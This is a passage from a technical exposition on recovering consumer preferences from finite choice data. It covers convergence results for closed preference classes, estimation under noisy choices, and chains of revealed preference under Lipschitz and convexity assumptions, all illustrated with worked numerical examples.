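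Asking about 0 would rule out this example, but the problem would remain. Suppose the options are the numbers between 0 and 1, and Bob's preference is transitive and locally strict. Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2021), in *Supplement to "Recovering Preferences from Finite Data"*, prove that for any exhaustive experiment, there are locally strict preferences that fit every answer so far but converge to total indifference. To build one, Alice assigns utilities between −½ and ½ to the numbers she has asked about, in the order Bob ranks them. Between each pair of neighbours, she adds a peak of 1 a third of the way along and a trough of −1 two-thirds of the way along, then joins all the points with straight lines. If 0.2 and 0.5 are neighbours, for example, the peak is at 0.3 and the trough is at 0.4. The utility is never flat, so the preference is locally strict. But as the numbers she has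 asked about get closer together, every number has both a peak and a trough close by. For any x and y, the fitted preference then ranks some number near x above some number near y, and another number near x below another near y, so the limit ranks x and y as equal.

### Why a closed class prevents this

Both constructions work because a sequence of locally strict preferences can converge to a preference that is not locally strict. A class of preferences is closed if it contains the limit of every convergent sequence of its members. The class of all locally strict preferences is not closed, so Chambers and colleagues require Alice to choose a smaller class that is closed.

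Their first theorem assumes a closed class of locally strict preferences, an exhaustive experiment, and a reasonably well-behaved space of options, such as the space of baskets or of lotteries. Under these conditions, any sequence of preferences from the class that fits the growing record converges, and all such sequences have the same limit. If Bob chooses according to a preference in the class, the limit is his preference. Even without assuming that he does, if for each finite record some member of the class fits it, then exactly one member fits all his answers together.

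The proof uses the set of admissible preferences that fit the first n answers. Each new answer can only remove preferences from this set, so the sets are nested, and by assumption none is empty. They are also closed subsets of a compact space, so at least one preference belongs to all of them. No more than one does, because under local strictness an exhaustive experiment separates any two admissible preferences. The sets therefore shrink towards a single preference, and Alice's picks converge to it whichever member she chooses at each stage.

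It follows that every pair Bob ranks strictly is finitely identified, even without monotonicity. Otherwise, at every stage, some preference that fits the record would rank his less preferred option at least as high as the other. Those preferences would converge to his own, so his own would also rank the pair that way, which contradicts his strict ranking. To confirm that a pair is settled, Alice still needs a way to compute whether any admissible preference fits the record with the opposite answer added. With expected utility, this means solving a set of linear inequalities.

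Expected utility also gives an example of a closed class. Alice can rescale the utilities of the schools so that they sum to zero and their squares sum to one, without changing how she ranks lotteries. Total indifference would require all the utilities to be zero, so no sequence of rescaled utilities can approach it.

For baskets of goods, the class of continuous, monotone preferences is closed if Alice weakens transitivity slightly, requiring only that x is at least as good as w whenever x is at least as good as y, y is strictly better than z, and z is at least as good as w. With full transitivity the class is not closed. Chambers and colleagues adapt an example by Birgit Grodal, a sequence of transitive preferences whose indifference curves get ever closer together around one basket. In the limit the curves meet there, so that basket ties with others that do not tie with each other. If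 Bob's preference is transitive, the fits still converge to it, because it also belongs to the wider class.

The theorem concerns rankings, not the utility numbers that represent them. *Recovering Utility* (Chambers, Echenique and Lambert, 2023) shows that the numbers can be wrong in the limit even when Alice has the ranking right throughout. If she divides a utility function by 1, then 2, then 3 and so on, every version represents the same preference, but the utility of every option shrinks towards zero, and a utility function that is zero everywhere represents total indifference. For lotteries over sums of money, she can prevent this in many standard models by fixing the utility of the smallest sum at 0 and of the largest at 1. The fitted utilities then converge whenever the preferences do.

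### Choices with random mistakes

When real subjects contradict themselves, there may be no admissible preference that fits all their answers. Mistakes also undermine the short proof for monotone preferences, since the one answer that seemed to settle a pair may be wrong. Chambers and colleagues therefore add a statistical version of the experiment. Alice now draws both options in each pair at random, independently of each other and of earlier draws. The distribution she draws from covers the whole space and almost never produces a pair between which Bob is indifferent. When Bob strictly prefers one option, he picks it with a probability above one half.

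Alice then chooses the preference in her class that disagrees with the fewest of Bob's answers. Chambers and colleagues call this the Kemeny-minimising estimator, after a standard measure of the distance between two rankings. They prove in their second theorem that, if the class is closed and locally strict and contains Bob's preference, the estimate converges to that preference in probability, meaning that for any margin of error, the chance that the estimate lies within it approaches 1 as the number of questions grows.

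A small calculation shows why counting disagreements works. Suppose Bob has a 40% chance of making a mistake on every pair, and a rival preference differs from his on a tenth of all pairs. His own preference agrees with 60% of his answers on average. The rival does equally well on the nine-tenths of pairs where the two preferences coincide, but on the remaining tenth it agrees with his answer only when he makes a mistake, which is 40% of the time. Overall, it agrees with 0.9 × 60% + 0.1 × 40% = 58% of his answers. His true preference should therefore match about 20 more answers than the rival over 1,000 questions, and about 200 more over 10,000. Random variation grows much more slowly than this lead.

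Local strictness ensures that two different preferences disagree on more than a negligible share of pairs. Otherwise, a rival could keep matching as many answers as the true preference. Alice must also compare the true preference with all its rivals at once, and some of them might fit the mistakes by chance. If she admitted every locally strict preference, one of them would fit every answer, slips included. Her random draws almost never use the same option twice, so no two answers can contradict each other, and a jagged utility like the one with peaks and troughs could reproduce them all. With a closed class, the share of answers each preference agrees with approaches its long-run value for all members together, so in a long enough experiment no rival far from the true preference stays ahead by luck. For classes that are not too rich, Chambers and colleagues also bound the number of questions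 needed.

Alice does not need to know how often Bob makes mistakes, or on which pairs. He may be nearly perfect on some pairs and barely better than a coin toss on others, and his error rate need not depend on how much better one option is. This assumption is much weaker than that of the Bradley–Terry model, in which a fixed formula turns the difference between two options' scores into the probability of choosing each. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) describes that model as the predominant approach to learning from pairwise comparisons, including those used to align language models with human preferences. Alice's estimator does need Bob to choose the better option more often than not on every pair he does not consider a tie, with at most negligible exceptions. If he systematically picks the worse option in some part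 of the space, more answers may only make her more confident in the wrong ranking there.

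## How chains of revealed preference come to rank any two options

An observer who only watches purchases cannot choose which baskets to compare, unlike an experimenter who offers pairs of options. The shopper's first three purchases left open whether she prefers A = (4, 4) to D = (10, 1.2), because no chain of revealed preference joined the two. More purchases can complete such a chain, and economists have proved that this eventually happens for a large class of preferences.

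### Approaching an indifference curve from both sides

In the late 1940s Ian Little of Oxford University proved that, with two goods and enough well-chosen prices, an observer can construct the equivalent of an indifference curve from purchases alone. Samuelson credited Little with this result in 1948 and offered another proof. It uses chains that lead down from a basket to find worse baskets, and chains that lead up to it to find better ones. As the steps get shorter, the worse and better baskets close in on a single curve between them.

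The same method ranks A and D. The shopper, who maximises x₁x₂, spends half her budget of 1 on each good. Suppose she makes three further purchases, E, F and G, at the prices below.

| Basket she bought | Price of meat | Price of vegetables | Next basket in the chain | Cost of that next basket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A = (4, 4) | 0.1250 | 0.1250 | E | 0.9988 |
| E = (5.03, 2.96) | 0.0994 | 0.1689 | F | 0.9982 |
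| F = (6.32, 2.19) | 0.0791 | 0.2283 | G | 0.9988 |
| G = (7.95, 1.62) | 0.0629 | 0.3086 | D = (10, 1.2) | 0.9993 |

At each of the four purchases, the next basket would have cost less than her budget, so the purchases form a chain from A to D. Every monotone preference that fits them therefore ranks A above D. She never had to buy D or choose between A and D. The older purchases B and C could not have been links in the chain because she likes both less than D.

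The new purchases also rule out the fitted utility that ranked D first, whose multipliers all equal 1. If she had that utility, she would have bought about 6.7 kg of meat and 2 kg of vegetables instead of E at the prices she faced.

### How many links a chain needs

Across the four links, each basket has about 1.257 times as much meat as the one before and 0.74 times as much of the vegetables. Since the shopper spends half her budget on each good, a basket with r times as much meat and s times as much of the vegetables as the one she bought costs (r + s)/2 times her budget. A strict link therefore requires r + s to be less than 2.

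To get from 4 kg of meat to 10 kg in N equal steps, r must be 2.5^(1/N), and s must be less than 2 − r. A chain of N links from A can therefore reach a basket with 10 kg of meat only if it has less than

4 × (2 − 2.5^(1/N))^N

kilograms of vegetables. Unequal steps would do worse. Three links reach only 1.06 kg, which is not enough for D, and four reach 1.22 kg, which is.

For chains that lead up to A from a basket with 10 kg of meat, the same reasoning gives a lower limit of 4/(2 − 0.4^(1/N))^N kilograms of vegetables. The two limits show Samuelson's two-sided approach at work:

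| Links | With 10 kg of meat, worse than A if vegetables are below | With 10 kg of meat, better than A if vegetables are above |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.70 kg | 2.14 kg |
| 4 | 1.22 kg | 1.90 kg |
| 10 | 1.46 kg | 1.73 kg |
| 100 | 1.586 kg | 1.613 kg |

The basket that really ties with A has 1.6 kg.

The limits converge slowly because every link loses some utility. A budget line is straight and the indifference curve bends away from it, so each step along the line lands on a slightly lower curve. If a step's length is measured as the logarithm of r, the proportional loss from a short step is roughly the square of its length. Doubling the number of links halves the length of each step and quarters the loss per step, so the total loss halves. Going from A to 10 kg of meat in N links loses a total of about (ln 2.5)²/N, or 0.84/N.

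Suppose D had 1.584 kg of vegetables instead of 1.2, which would raise its utility from 12 to 15.84. The chain could then lose only 1% of A's utility of 16. The approximate loss, 0.84/N, falls to 1% at about N = 84, and the exact formula gives 85 links. If D's utility were 15.99, the chain would need 1,344 links. The number of links needed to rank two baskets grows without limit as their utilities approach a tie.

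These are the shortest possible chains, at prices picked to suit them, and they leave almost no margin for error. When the shopper bought G, for example, D would have cost only 0.07% less than her budget. Longer chains leave a wider margin. Eight equal links from A to the original D would leave about 0.9% of the budget unspent at every link, compared with 0.12% for four. An observer who cannot choose the prices may therefore find a long chain in the record before a short one.

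### From two goods to many

Houthakker extended the construction to any number of goods in 1950. He moved prices in small steps from those at which the consumer bought one basket towards those at which she bought another, adjusting her income at each step so that successive purchases formed a chain. With more than two goods, the weak axiom no longer prevents chains from returning to their starting point, so he needed the strong axiom.

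These constructions assume that the observer knows what the consumer would buy at any prices. They leave open whether two different preferences could produce all the same purchases. Mas-Colell (1977), in *The Recoverability of Consumers' Preferences from Market Demand Behavior*, showed that if a consumer's preference is continuous, monotone, strictly convex and Lipschitzian, no other preference of this kind generates the same demand function. Demand determines the slope of the indifference surface through each basket. The Lipschitz condition limits how unevenly those surfaces can draw together, so only one set of surfaces fits the slopes.

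As Kübler and colleagues report, Mas-Colell also showed that whenever such a consumer strictly prefers x to y, there are prices and incomes at which her purchases would reveal that preference. But he did not address how an observer would find those prices and incomes. Someone reading a supermarket's records also cannot set the prices a chain requires, such as 0.0994 for meat and 0.1689 for vegetables.

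### The chain theorem

Kübler and colleagues prove that the observer does not need to find the right prices if the observed prices are varied enough. They fix income at 1 and assume that the observed prices become dense, which means that for any list of positive prices and any margin, however small, the observer eventually sees prices within that margin of the list. The prices can arrive in any order.

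A basket x is revealed preferred to a basket y after n observations if those observations include a chain of purchases linking x to y. The first basket in the chain contains no more of any good than x, the last contains at least as much of every good as y, and each basket after the first cost strictly less than the consumer's budget when she bought the one before it. She need not have bought x or y. A theorem states that if her preference is continuous, monotone, strictly convex and Lipschitzian, she strictly prefers x to y if and only if x is revealed preferred to y after some finite number of observations.

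Every link in a chain reflects a strict preference, so a chain from x to y can exist only if the consumer prefers x to y. The harder part is proving the converse, that some chain eventually reveals every strict preference. For this, Kübler and colleagues adapt an argument of Mas-Colell's, which compares the consumer's preference with a second one built from whatever the chains fail to reveal.

Hold basket A fixed, and let T be the set of baskets that no chain reveals to be worse than A, however long the record becomes. Every basket that the shopper finds at least as good as A belongs to T, because chains never contradict her preference. The aim is to show that T contains nothing else. Then D, which she likes less than A, lies outside T, so some chain leads from A to D.

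Suppose instead that T also contains a basket w that she likes less than A. Kübler and colleagues define a second preference by moving every member of T above every basket outside it. Within T, the second preference keeps the shopper's own order:

- If v is in T, then u is at least as good as v when u is also in T and the shopper finds u at least as good as v.
- If v is outside T, then u is at least as good as v when u belongs to the smallest convex set that contains both T and every basket the shopper finds at least as good as v.

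The convex set in the second rule fills in mixtures, so that the new preference is convex as well as monotone.

Because T contains w, this promotion makes the second preference differ from the shopper's. It would change nothing if T contained only the baskets at least as good as A, since those already rank above all the others. The shopper eventually buys a basket with slightly less of both goods than A, so a basket with slightly less of both than that is revealed worse than A and lies outside T. If this last basket is close enough to A, she prefers it to w, but the second preference ranks w above it.

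Yet a consumer with the second preference would make the same purchases. Suppose instead that at some prices the shopper buys v, but a different affordable basket ranks above v under the second preference. She strictly prefers v to everything else she can afford, so only the promotion of T could have reversed the ranking. Then v must be outside T, and some member of T, say u, must be affordable.

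Since v is outside T, a chain leads from A to v. Prices become dense, so the observer eventually sees prices very close to these at which u costs strictly less than the budget. Demand is continuous, so the shopper then buys a basket v′ very close to v. The links of the chain are strict, so they still hold after a small enough change, and the chain from A reaches v′ too. She bought v′ when she could have had u for less, so the chain extends to u and reveals that u is worse than A, which contradicts u being in T.

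The two preferences therefore generate the same demand, so by Mas-Colell's uniqueness theorem they are the same preference. This contradicts their different rankings of w, so T contains no such basket. This step requires only the shopper's own preference to be Lipschitzian. The condition would be hard to check for the second preference, because that preference's definition depends on an infinite record.

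For the same reason, the observer does not have to see her buy exactly E, F and G. Each link in the chain from A to D leaves some money unspent, so purchases close enough to these three also form a chain. Since the chain has finitely many links and the prices become dense, the observer eventually sees a suitable purchase for each link.

Kübler and colleagues note that prices from a closed and bounded range are enough to rank a given pair of baskets if the consumer's indifference surfaces stay away from the edges, where she would have none of some good. This shopper's curves do, because a basket without meat or without vegetables is worth nothing to her. Her chain from A to D uses meat prices between 0.063 and 0.125 and vegetable prices between 0.125 and 0.309. In the 2022 revision, Kübler and colleagues also prove a local version. They assume that preferences are smooth, which is a stronger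 condition than being Lipschitzian, and show that if the observed purchases become dense in an open convex region of baskets, they reveal every strict preference within that region.

### Convergence and a test that can stop

In 1978, Mas-Colell took a different approach to finite data. He considered an observer who sees purchases from more and more budgets and, at each stage, picks a preference that fits all the purchases so far. As Chambers and colleagues describe his assumptions, demand must satisfy a boundary condition as prices approach zero and must not react too sharply to changes in income. The fitted preferences then converge to the one that generated the purchases, whichever ones the observer picks.

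This gives a second route to finite identification, by the same argument as for choices between two options. After some finite number of choices, no admissible preference that fits the record ranks D at least as high as A.

The observer cannot tell from convergence alone when that point has come. Kübler and colleagues provide a test by extending Afriat's inequalities. The observer treats D as one more purchase, at unknown prices, and looks for utility numbers, multipliers and prices that satisfy all the inequalities while giving D at least as much utility as A. Setting D's multiplier to 1 keeps the problem linear, so a computer can solve it in finitely many steps. If there is no solution, no continuous, convex preference that favours more over less can fit the record and rank D at least as high as A, so the observer can stop.

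With E, F and G in the record, we can tell without a computer that A ranks above D. In the month she bought A, E cost 0.00125 less than her budget, so Afriat's inequality for that month requires E's utility to be below A's by at least 0.00125 times A's multiplier. The multiplier is positive, so E has less utility than A in every solution. The inequalities for the other three links put F below E, G below F and D below G.

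Lipschitz conditions can also apply to demand itself. *Non-Smooth Integrability Theory* (2022) shows how to calculate a utility function from a demand function that changes at a bounded rate within any small region and always exhausts the budget. If every basket containing some of each good is one the consumer would buy at some prices, and a technical condition on the range of her purchases holds, only one preference in a broad class fits her demand. The paper also proves that, among demand functions that satisfy the bounds on the rate of change uniformly and meet one further axiom, the utility depends continuously on demand, so a small enough error in estimating what she buys causes only a small error in her estimated utility.

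### Each strict preference, but never all of them

No fixed number of purchases is enough to reveal every strict preference, because a chain that starts with the purchase of A can't have more links than there are purchases in the record. With 24 purchases, a chain from A to a basket with 10 kg of meat has at most 24 links, so it loses at least 3.5% of A's utility. The purchases therefore can't reveal that A is preferred to such a basket if the basket's utility is less than 3.5% below A's.

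Suppose the shopper's record covers 24 months and includes A. No choice of prices for the other 23 months could reveal that she prefers A to a basket with 10 kg of meat and 1.55 kg of vegetables, which she values at 15.5. There would be no chain from A to that basket, so some monotone and convex preference would fit all 24 purchases and rank the basket above A. A longer record could settle this pair, but other pairs with a smaller difference in value would remain unsettled.

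Kübler and colleagues emphasise that their result is possible because they do not fix the number of observations in advance. The observer cannot calculate this number beforehand either, because it depends on how strongly the shopper prefers one basket to the other, which is part of what the observer is trying to learn. The theorem guarantees only that if she strictly prefers one basket, a finite number of observations will reveal that preference.

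If she is indifferent between two baskets, no chain will lead from either one to the other. For example, she values a basket with 10 kg of meat and 1.6 kg of vegetables at 16, the same as A. A hundred links in each direction can show that a basket with 10 kg of meat must have between 1.586 and 1.613 kg of vegetables to tie with A. More links would narrow this range, but it would always include baskets that don't tie with A, and we could not tell from her recorded choices which one does.

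A finite record of choices cannot rank every pair of options, but it can rank infinitely many pairs. Kübler and colleagues prove that if the consumer strictly prefers x to every basket in a closed and bounded set, a single finite set of observations can reveal that x is better than all of them. The proof uses compactness, as did the proof for two options.

The example needs only seven purchases. Four are A, E, F and G, and the other three are E, F and G with both the quantities and the prices of meat and vegetables swapped. If a basket contains at most 10 kg of each good and the shopper values the basket at 12 or less, it would have cost less than her budget in at least one of those seven months. A chain leads from A to each of the seven purchases, so the purchases together show that she prefers A to every such basket.

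All of this assumes a consumer who makes no mistakes and an observer who records prices and quantities exactly. Kübler and colleagues say their results therefore do not apply directly to empirical work, where measurements contain errors and a violation of the strong axiom does not show whether the consumer was irrational or her tastes changed. They see the theorem's value as establishing when preferences can be identified in principle, since no amount of empirical work could succeed if they cannot.

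### Forecasting what she will buy

An observer may care more about what the shopper will buy at new prices than about how she ranks two particular baskets. Suppose meat costs 1/9 and vegetables 1/7. She would buy 4.5 kg of meat and 3.5 kg of vegetables, but the observer does not know this. The record contains two purchases at similar prices, (4.2, 3.7) and (4.8, 3.25).

She could afford either of these baskets at the new prices with a little money left over, so whatever she buys now must be better than both. It therefore cannot be a basket that she could have afforded when she bought either of them. On the new budget line, the first purchase rules out less than 3.88 kg of meat, and the second rules out more than 4.97 kg. If the record also contained (4.4, 3.577) and (4.6, 3.421), the possible range would shrink to 4.38 to 4.64 kg.

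Kübler and colleagues prove that, with enough observations, the range becomes as narrow as the observer likes. At any given prices, they exclude a basket from the forecast if the consumer could afford another that is revealed preferred to it. This rule never excludes the basket she would actually choose. For any closed and bounded set of prices within the region the data cover, and any margin of error, a finite number of observations is enough to bring every remaining basket, at all those prices, within that margin of what she would buy. The observer can also calculate how wide the forecast is after n observations, because finitely many linear inequalities describe the remaining baskets.

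Although no single n works for all pairs of baskets, one does work for all these prices, because near ties affect a forecast much less than a ranking. Under strict convexity, any basket on the budget line that is almost as good as her favourite must also be close to it, so if the observer cannot tell which of the two she prefers, the forecast is off by only a small amount.

### Inferring preferences from market prices alone

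Kübler and colleagues' main result is that, under some conditions, an observer can recover each person's preferences without seeing what anyone buys. They study an exchange economy, where people start with stocks of goods and trade at prices that balance supply and demand. The observer sees only everyone's initial stocks and the resulting prices, which are enough to calculate each person's income and the group's total consumption. The observer then considers every way of dividing that total among individuals so that each spends exactly their income and satisfies the strong axiom. As observations accumulate, the divisions that pass this test come close to what people actually consumed, and chains of revealed preference can again rank any strictly ranked pair in the region the data cover. This works only if incomes vary separately and people's responses to income are distinctive enough. Kübler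 and colleagues show that it can fail for two people with identical preferences who, like the shopper in the example, buy proportionally more of everything as their income rises, because changing their preferences in opposite directions can alter what each person buys without changing their total at any of the observed prices and incomes. The problem disappears if the observed incomes extend all the way down towards zero. Even when the observer can recover everyone's preferences, market prices are harder to forecast than purchases. The observer can find prices at which supply and demand nearly balance, but these may be far from the prices at which they balance exactly, because small changes in an economy can move its equilibrium prices a long way.

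## Why Lipschitz continuity and convexity are needed but cannot be tested

By the chain theorem, a shopper's purchases will eventually reveal each of her strict preferences if her preference is continuous, monotone, strictly convex and Lipschitzian. If either convexity or the Lipschitz condition fails, some strict preferences may never show up in her purchases, however long the record. Yet no finite record of purchases at fixed prices per kilogram can show that her indifference curves have dents, which would violate convexity, or that they draw together too unevenly, which would violate the Lipschitz condition.

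### How unevenly indifference curves may draw together

Kübler and colleagues take their definition of a Lipschitzian preference from Mas-Colell. Write R₊(z) for the set of baskets at least as good as z, and δ(x, R₊(z)) for the shortest distance from x to that set. A continuous, monotone and convex preference is Lipschitzian if we can choose, for any positive number r, positive constants H and ε that guarantee

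δ(x, R₊(z)) ≤ H · δ(y, R₊(z))

whenever the shopper is indifferent between x and y, z is less than ε away from x, and all three baskets contain between 1/(1 + r) and 1 + r of every good.

The baskets x and y lie on the same indifference curve, and a slightly better basket z lies on another curve just above. The condition is that the gap between the two curves at x is at most H times the gap at y, and vice versa. A larger region may need a larger H, but within a region the same H must work for all neighbouring curves, however close together.

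The shopper who maximises x₁x₂ meets the condition. She is indifferent between A = (4, 4) and (10, 1.6), both worth 16 to her. The curve for baskets worth 1% more is about 28 grams from A and 16 grams from (10, 1.6), a ratio of 1.8. Among baskets with between 0.1 and 10 kg of each good, the ratio for nearby curves never goes much above 7, so H = 8 works there.

Now suppose that another shopper's indifference curves, in the range from 4 to 5 kg of meat, are

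x₂ = 16/x₁ + (x₁ − c)³/20,

with one curve for each c between 4 and 5. A lower c means a higher curve. The curves slope downwards and bow in towards the origin, so they look perfectly ordinary on a graph. But consider how much vegetable separates the curve for c = 4 from its neighbours:

| Neighbouring curve | Gap at 4 kg of meat | Gap at 5 kg of meat | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| c = 4.1 | 0.05 g | 13.6 g | 271 |
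| c = 4.01 | 0.00005 g | 1.5 g | about 29,700 |

Each time the neighbour moves ten times closer, the ratio grows about a hundredfold. No H is large enough, so this preference is not Lipschitzian.

This matters because an observer infers the slopes of indifference curves from purchases. When a shopper buys a basket with some of both goods, her budget line has the same slope as her indifference curve at that point, so the price ratio gives the rate at which she would trade one good for the other. To recover the whole curve, the observer has to start at one point and follow the slopes.

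For the second shopper, the observer could follow two different curves from A that both match the slopes. One is her true indifference curve, which reaches (5, 3.25). The other is x₁x₂ = 16, which reaches (5, 3.2). At every basket along it, this curve has the same slope as her indifference curve through that basket. She strictly prefers A to (5, 3.2), but the slopes don't rule out that she is indifferent between them.

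### Two preferences with the same demand

A second preference needs a curve through every basket, and these curves cannot cross, so one false curve is not enough. But in Mas-Colell's 1977 example, two complete sets of curves have the same slope at every basket, so two monotone and strictly convex preferences generate the same demand. Yet for some baskets x and y, one preference ranks x strictly above y and the other ranks y strictly above x.

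If two preferences explain every purchase but rank baskets x and y differently, no chain of revealed preference can connect x and y. A chain from x to y, for example, would force both preferences to rank x higher. Collecting data at more prices does not help, because consumers with these two preferences would buy the same basket at every price. Neither preference can be Lipschitzian, since that would contradict Mas-Colell's uniqueness theorem.

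*Non-Smooth Integrability Theory* points out that, if demand is only known to be continuous, someone who estimates utility from purchases can estimate demand without error and still get the utility function wrong.

However, both preferences would lead the consumer to buy the same things at any prices, so an observer who only wants to forecast her purchases does not need to know which is right. The difference matters if someone offers her a direct choice between x and y, or wants to know which would leave her better off.

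### Baskets that no price can make her buy

Convexity is needed because, without it, the same purchases can fit different preferences. Osborne and Rubinstein's consumer always spends her whole budget on the cheaper good, and buys only one good when prices are equal. She could be maximising either x₁ + x₂ or x₁² + x₂². The sum ranks (1, 1) above (1.9, 0), by 2 to 1.9, while the sum of squares ranks (1.9, 0) higher, by 3.61 to 2.

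If a shopper's utility is the sum of the squares of the quantities of two goods, her indifference curves are quarter circles that bulge away from the origin. The best basket on any budget line is at one of its ends, so she never buys (1, 1), whatever the prices. The observer therefore learns little from her purchases about how she ranks baskets that contain both goods.

Her purchases do reveal some of her preferences. If meat costs 1/2.1 and vegetables cost 0.48, she spends 1 on 2.1 kg of meat when she could have bought (1, 1) for 0.956. By varying the prices, the observer can learn that she prefers k kilograms of meat alone to (1, 1) for any k above 2. If k is less than 1, (1, 1) is better because it contains more of both goods. If k is between 1 and 2, her purchases never show which she prefers. A consumer who maximises the larger of the two quantities would also buy only the cheaper good,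 but would treat 1 kg of meat as equal to (1, 1). The tie comes at about 1.41 kg under the sum of squares and at 2 kg under the simple sum.

If the observer assumes convexity, two purchases are enough to infer that she prefers (1, 1) to (1.9, 0). In one month meat costs 1/1.95 and vegetables cost 0.52, and she buys 1.95 kg of meat. In the next the prices swap, and she buys 1.95 kg of vegetables. She could have bought (1.9, 0) in either month with money left over, so she strictly prefers both purchases to it. Under convexity, the basket halfway between them, (0.975, 0.975), is at least as good as the worse of the two, so it is also better than (1.9, 0). The basket (1, 1), which has more of both goods, is better still.

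This argument mixes two purchases, whereas a chain only follows one purchase to the next. The observer needs the mixture because no chain will ever lead from (1, 1) to (1.9, 0). The chain theorem does not apply here, since the simple sum is convex but not strictly convex.

### Why purchases cannot refute either assumption

The observer cannot tell from the purchases whether the convexity assumption was right. Every purchase by the consumer who maximises x₁² + x₂² is also consistent with maximising x₁ + x₂, which represents a convex preference. More generally, Afriat's theorem shows that any finite record that fits a monotone preference also fits a concave utility function.

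Strict convexity is a partial exception, because some choices can refute it. The shopper who bought one brand of beans on Monday and the other on Tuesday, at the same prices, had more than one best basket in her budget set, which no strictly convex preference allows. But any record that satisfies SARP fits some strictly convex preference, even if the shopper's own preference is not strictly convex.

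The corresponding result for the Lipschitz condition uses smooth preferences. In the 2022 version of their paper, Kübler and colleagues call a preference smooth if it has a utility function that is twice continuously differentiable wherever the bundle contains some of every good, that rises with more of any good, and whose indifference surfaces are curved everywhere. All smooth preferences are Lipschitzian.

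Rochet and Chiappori (1987), in *Revealed Preferences and Differentiable Demand*, introduced a stronger version of SARP that a finite record satisfies exactly when a smooth preference can explain it. With income fixed at 1, the only added requirement is that the consumer never buys the same basket at two different price lists. Any record that satisfies this version fits a smooth preference, and therefore a Lipschitzian one, so it cannot refute the Lipschitz condition.

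A record that fails does refute smoothness. Suppose a shopper buys A when both goods cost 1/8, and buys it again when meat costs 0.0002 and vegetables cost 0.2498. The first purchase implies that, at A, she would trade a kilogram of meat for a kilogram of vegetables. The second implies that she would trade a kilogram of meat for less than a gram of vegetables. A smooth indifference curve has only one slope at A, so hers must have a kink there.

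A preference can be Lipschitzian even if it is kinked rather than smooth. For example, a shopper's utility might be the smaller of x₁²x₂ and x₁x₂², where x₁ and x₂ are the amounts of meat and vegetables she buys. She buys equal amounts of the two whenever neither costs more than twice as much as the other, so a small change in prices often leaves the proportions unchanged. Kübler and colleagues report that a preference is Lipschitzian whenever purchases change at a bounded rate as income changes, within any closed and bounded range of positive prices and incomes. This shopper's purchases rise in proportion to her income, so her preference is Lipschitzian.

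Repeated baskets probably cannot refute the Lipschitz condition either. Lee and Wong (2005), in *Revealed preference and differentiable demand*, prove that any finite record that satisfies SARP fits a strictly concave utility function whose demand function is infinitely differentiable. Such a demand function changes at a bounded rate with income. Together with the result Kübler and colleagues report, this suggests that every finite record satisfying SARP fits some Lipschitzian preference. Kübler and colleagues say only that they know of no revealed-preference characterisation of the condition.

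Part of the difficulty is that the condition requires only that some H exists. A similar condition on demand limits the ratio of the distance between two baskets to the distance between their price lists. When the shopper moved from E to F in her chain, this ratio was about 24, with baskets measured in kilograms. Those two purchases would disprove an economist's claim that the ratio never exceeds 20. But no finite number of purchases could disprove the claim that some limit exists, because a finite list of ratios always has a largest member. A numerical limit makes the condition testable and also affects how many observations the observer needs.

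An observer who knew the whole demand function could check a condition of this kind directly. Hosoya (2020), in *Recoverability revisited*, proves that if demand changes at a bounded rate with income and the consumer buys a wide enough range of baskets, only one preference in a broad class can have generated that demand. An observer with a finite record cannot check the condition, because it depends on purchases she has not seen.

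### Two versions of the chain theorem

Kübler and colleagues assumed Lipschitzian preferences in 2020 and 2021. In 2022, they assumed smooth preferences instead and added the result for purchases from a single region of baskets.

They explain that smoothness simplifies many proofs and that most of the results hold under weaker conditions. Smoothness also helps with the regional result. If a preference is smooth and income is 1, the consumer buys each basket that contains some of every good at exactly one price list, so a region of baskets corresponds to a region of prices. This may fail with Lipschitzian preferences. The shopper who buys equal amounts chooses the same basket at many price lists, so it is unclear which region of prices the observer should study.

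A weaker condition might be enough. Kübler and colleagues cite Diasakos and Gerasimou's *Preference for Invertible Demand*, which proves that each basket can have its own price list even when preferences are not smooth in this sense. But the paper's conditions do not imply that preferences are Lipschitzian, and economists do not know whether those conditions allow an observer to identify a preference from demand.

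The 2022 assumption has the advantage that a single repeated basket can refute it. The earlier theorem may still apply then, if the preference is Lipschitzian and prices vary over the full range. But a record without repeated baskets does not show that the shopper's preference is smooth. The shopper whose curves contain the term (x₁ − c)³/20 would never buy the same basket in that range at two price lists, because her curves have just one slope at each basket there. Her purchases there would pass Rochet and Chiappori's test every month, although her preference is not even Lipschitzian.

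### What makes a chain valid

The Lipschitz assumption is needed to guarantee that a chain will turn up for every strictly ranked pair, and in that sense Kübler and colleagues are right that it "cannot be dispensed with". The chains themselves are valid without it, because each link needs only a purchase, a cheaper alternative and a shopper who always buys the best basket she can afford according to one monotone preference. The chain from A through E, F and G to D would still be valid if her indifference curves had dents, or if they drew together as unevenly as those in Mas-Colell's example.

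The purchases of the three consumers who buy only the cheaper good reveal that 2.1 kg of meat is better than (1, 1). This is correct for all three, including the two whose preferences are not convex. No chain ranks bundles they disagree about, such as (1.9, 0) and (1, 1). An observer who accepts only rankings backed by chains would therefore make no mistake about any of the three.

The untestable assumptions are less worrying because an observer who has found a chain can rely on it without believing that the shopper's preference is Lipschitzian or convex. If the assumptions are false, the observer may never get an answer, but will not get a wrong one from a chain.

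Other ways of ranking baskets do not have this protection. Kübler and colleagues use Afriat's inequalities to test whether any continuous and convex preference could fit the record and reverse a ranking. After the purchases of 1.95 kg of meat and 1.95 kg of vegetables, no such preference could rank (1.9, 0) at least as high as (1, 1), so the observer would conclude that (1, 1) is better. That is right for the consumer who maximises x₁ + x₂ but wrong for the one who makes the same purchases while maximising x₁² + x₂², because the second consumer's preferences are not convex.

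The absence of a chain also becomes harder to interpret. If the chain theorem applies and prices have varied widely for a long time, an observer might reasonably suspect that two unranked baskets are close to a tie. If the theorem's assumptions fail, the shopper might strongly prefer one of them. The consumer who maximises the sum of squares gives (1.9, 0) nearly twice the score of (1, 1), but an observer of her purchases would never find out which she prefers.

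The distinction does not remove the need to assume that she maximises a single monotone preference. A violation of GARP would refute that assumption, but her choices could satisfy GARP even if it were false. For example, her tastes might have changed between buying A and buying G without producing a cycle in the record. The chain from A to D would then combine preferences from before and after the change, and might not describe her tastes at either time.

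### Budgets that can refute convexity

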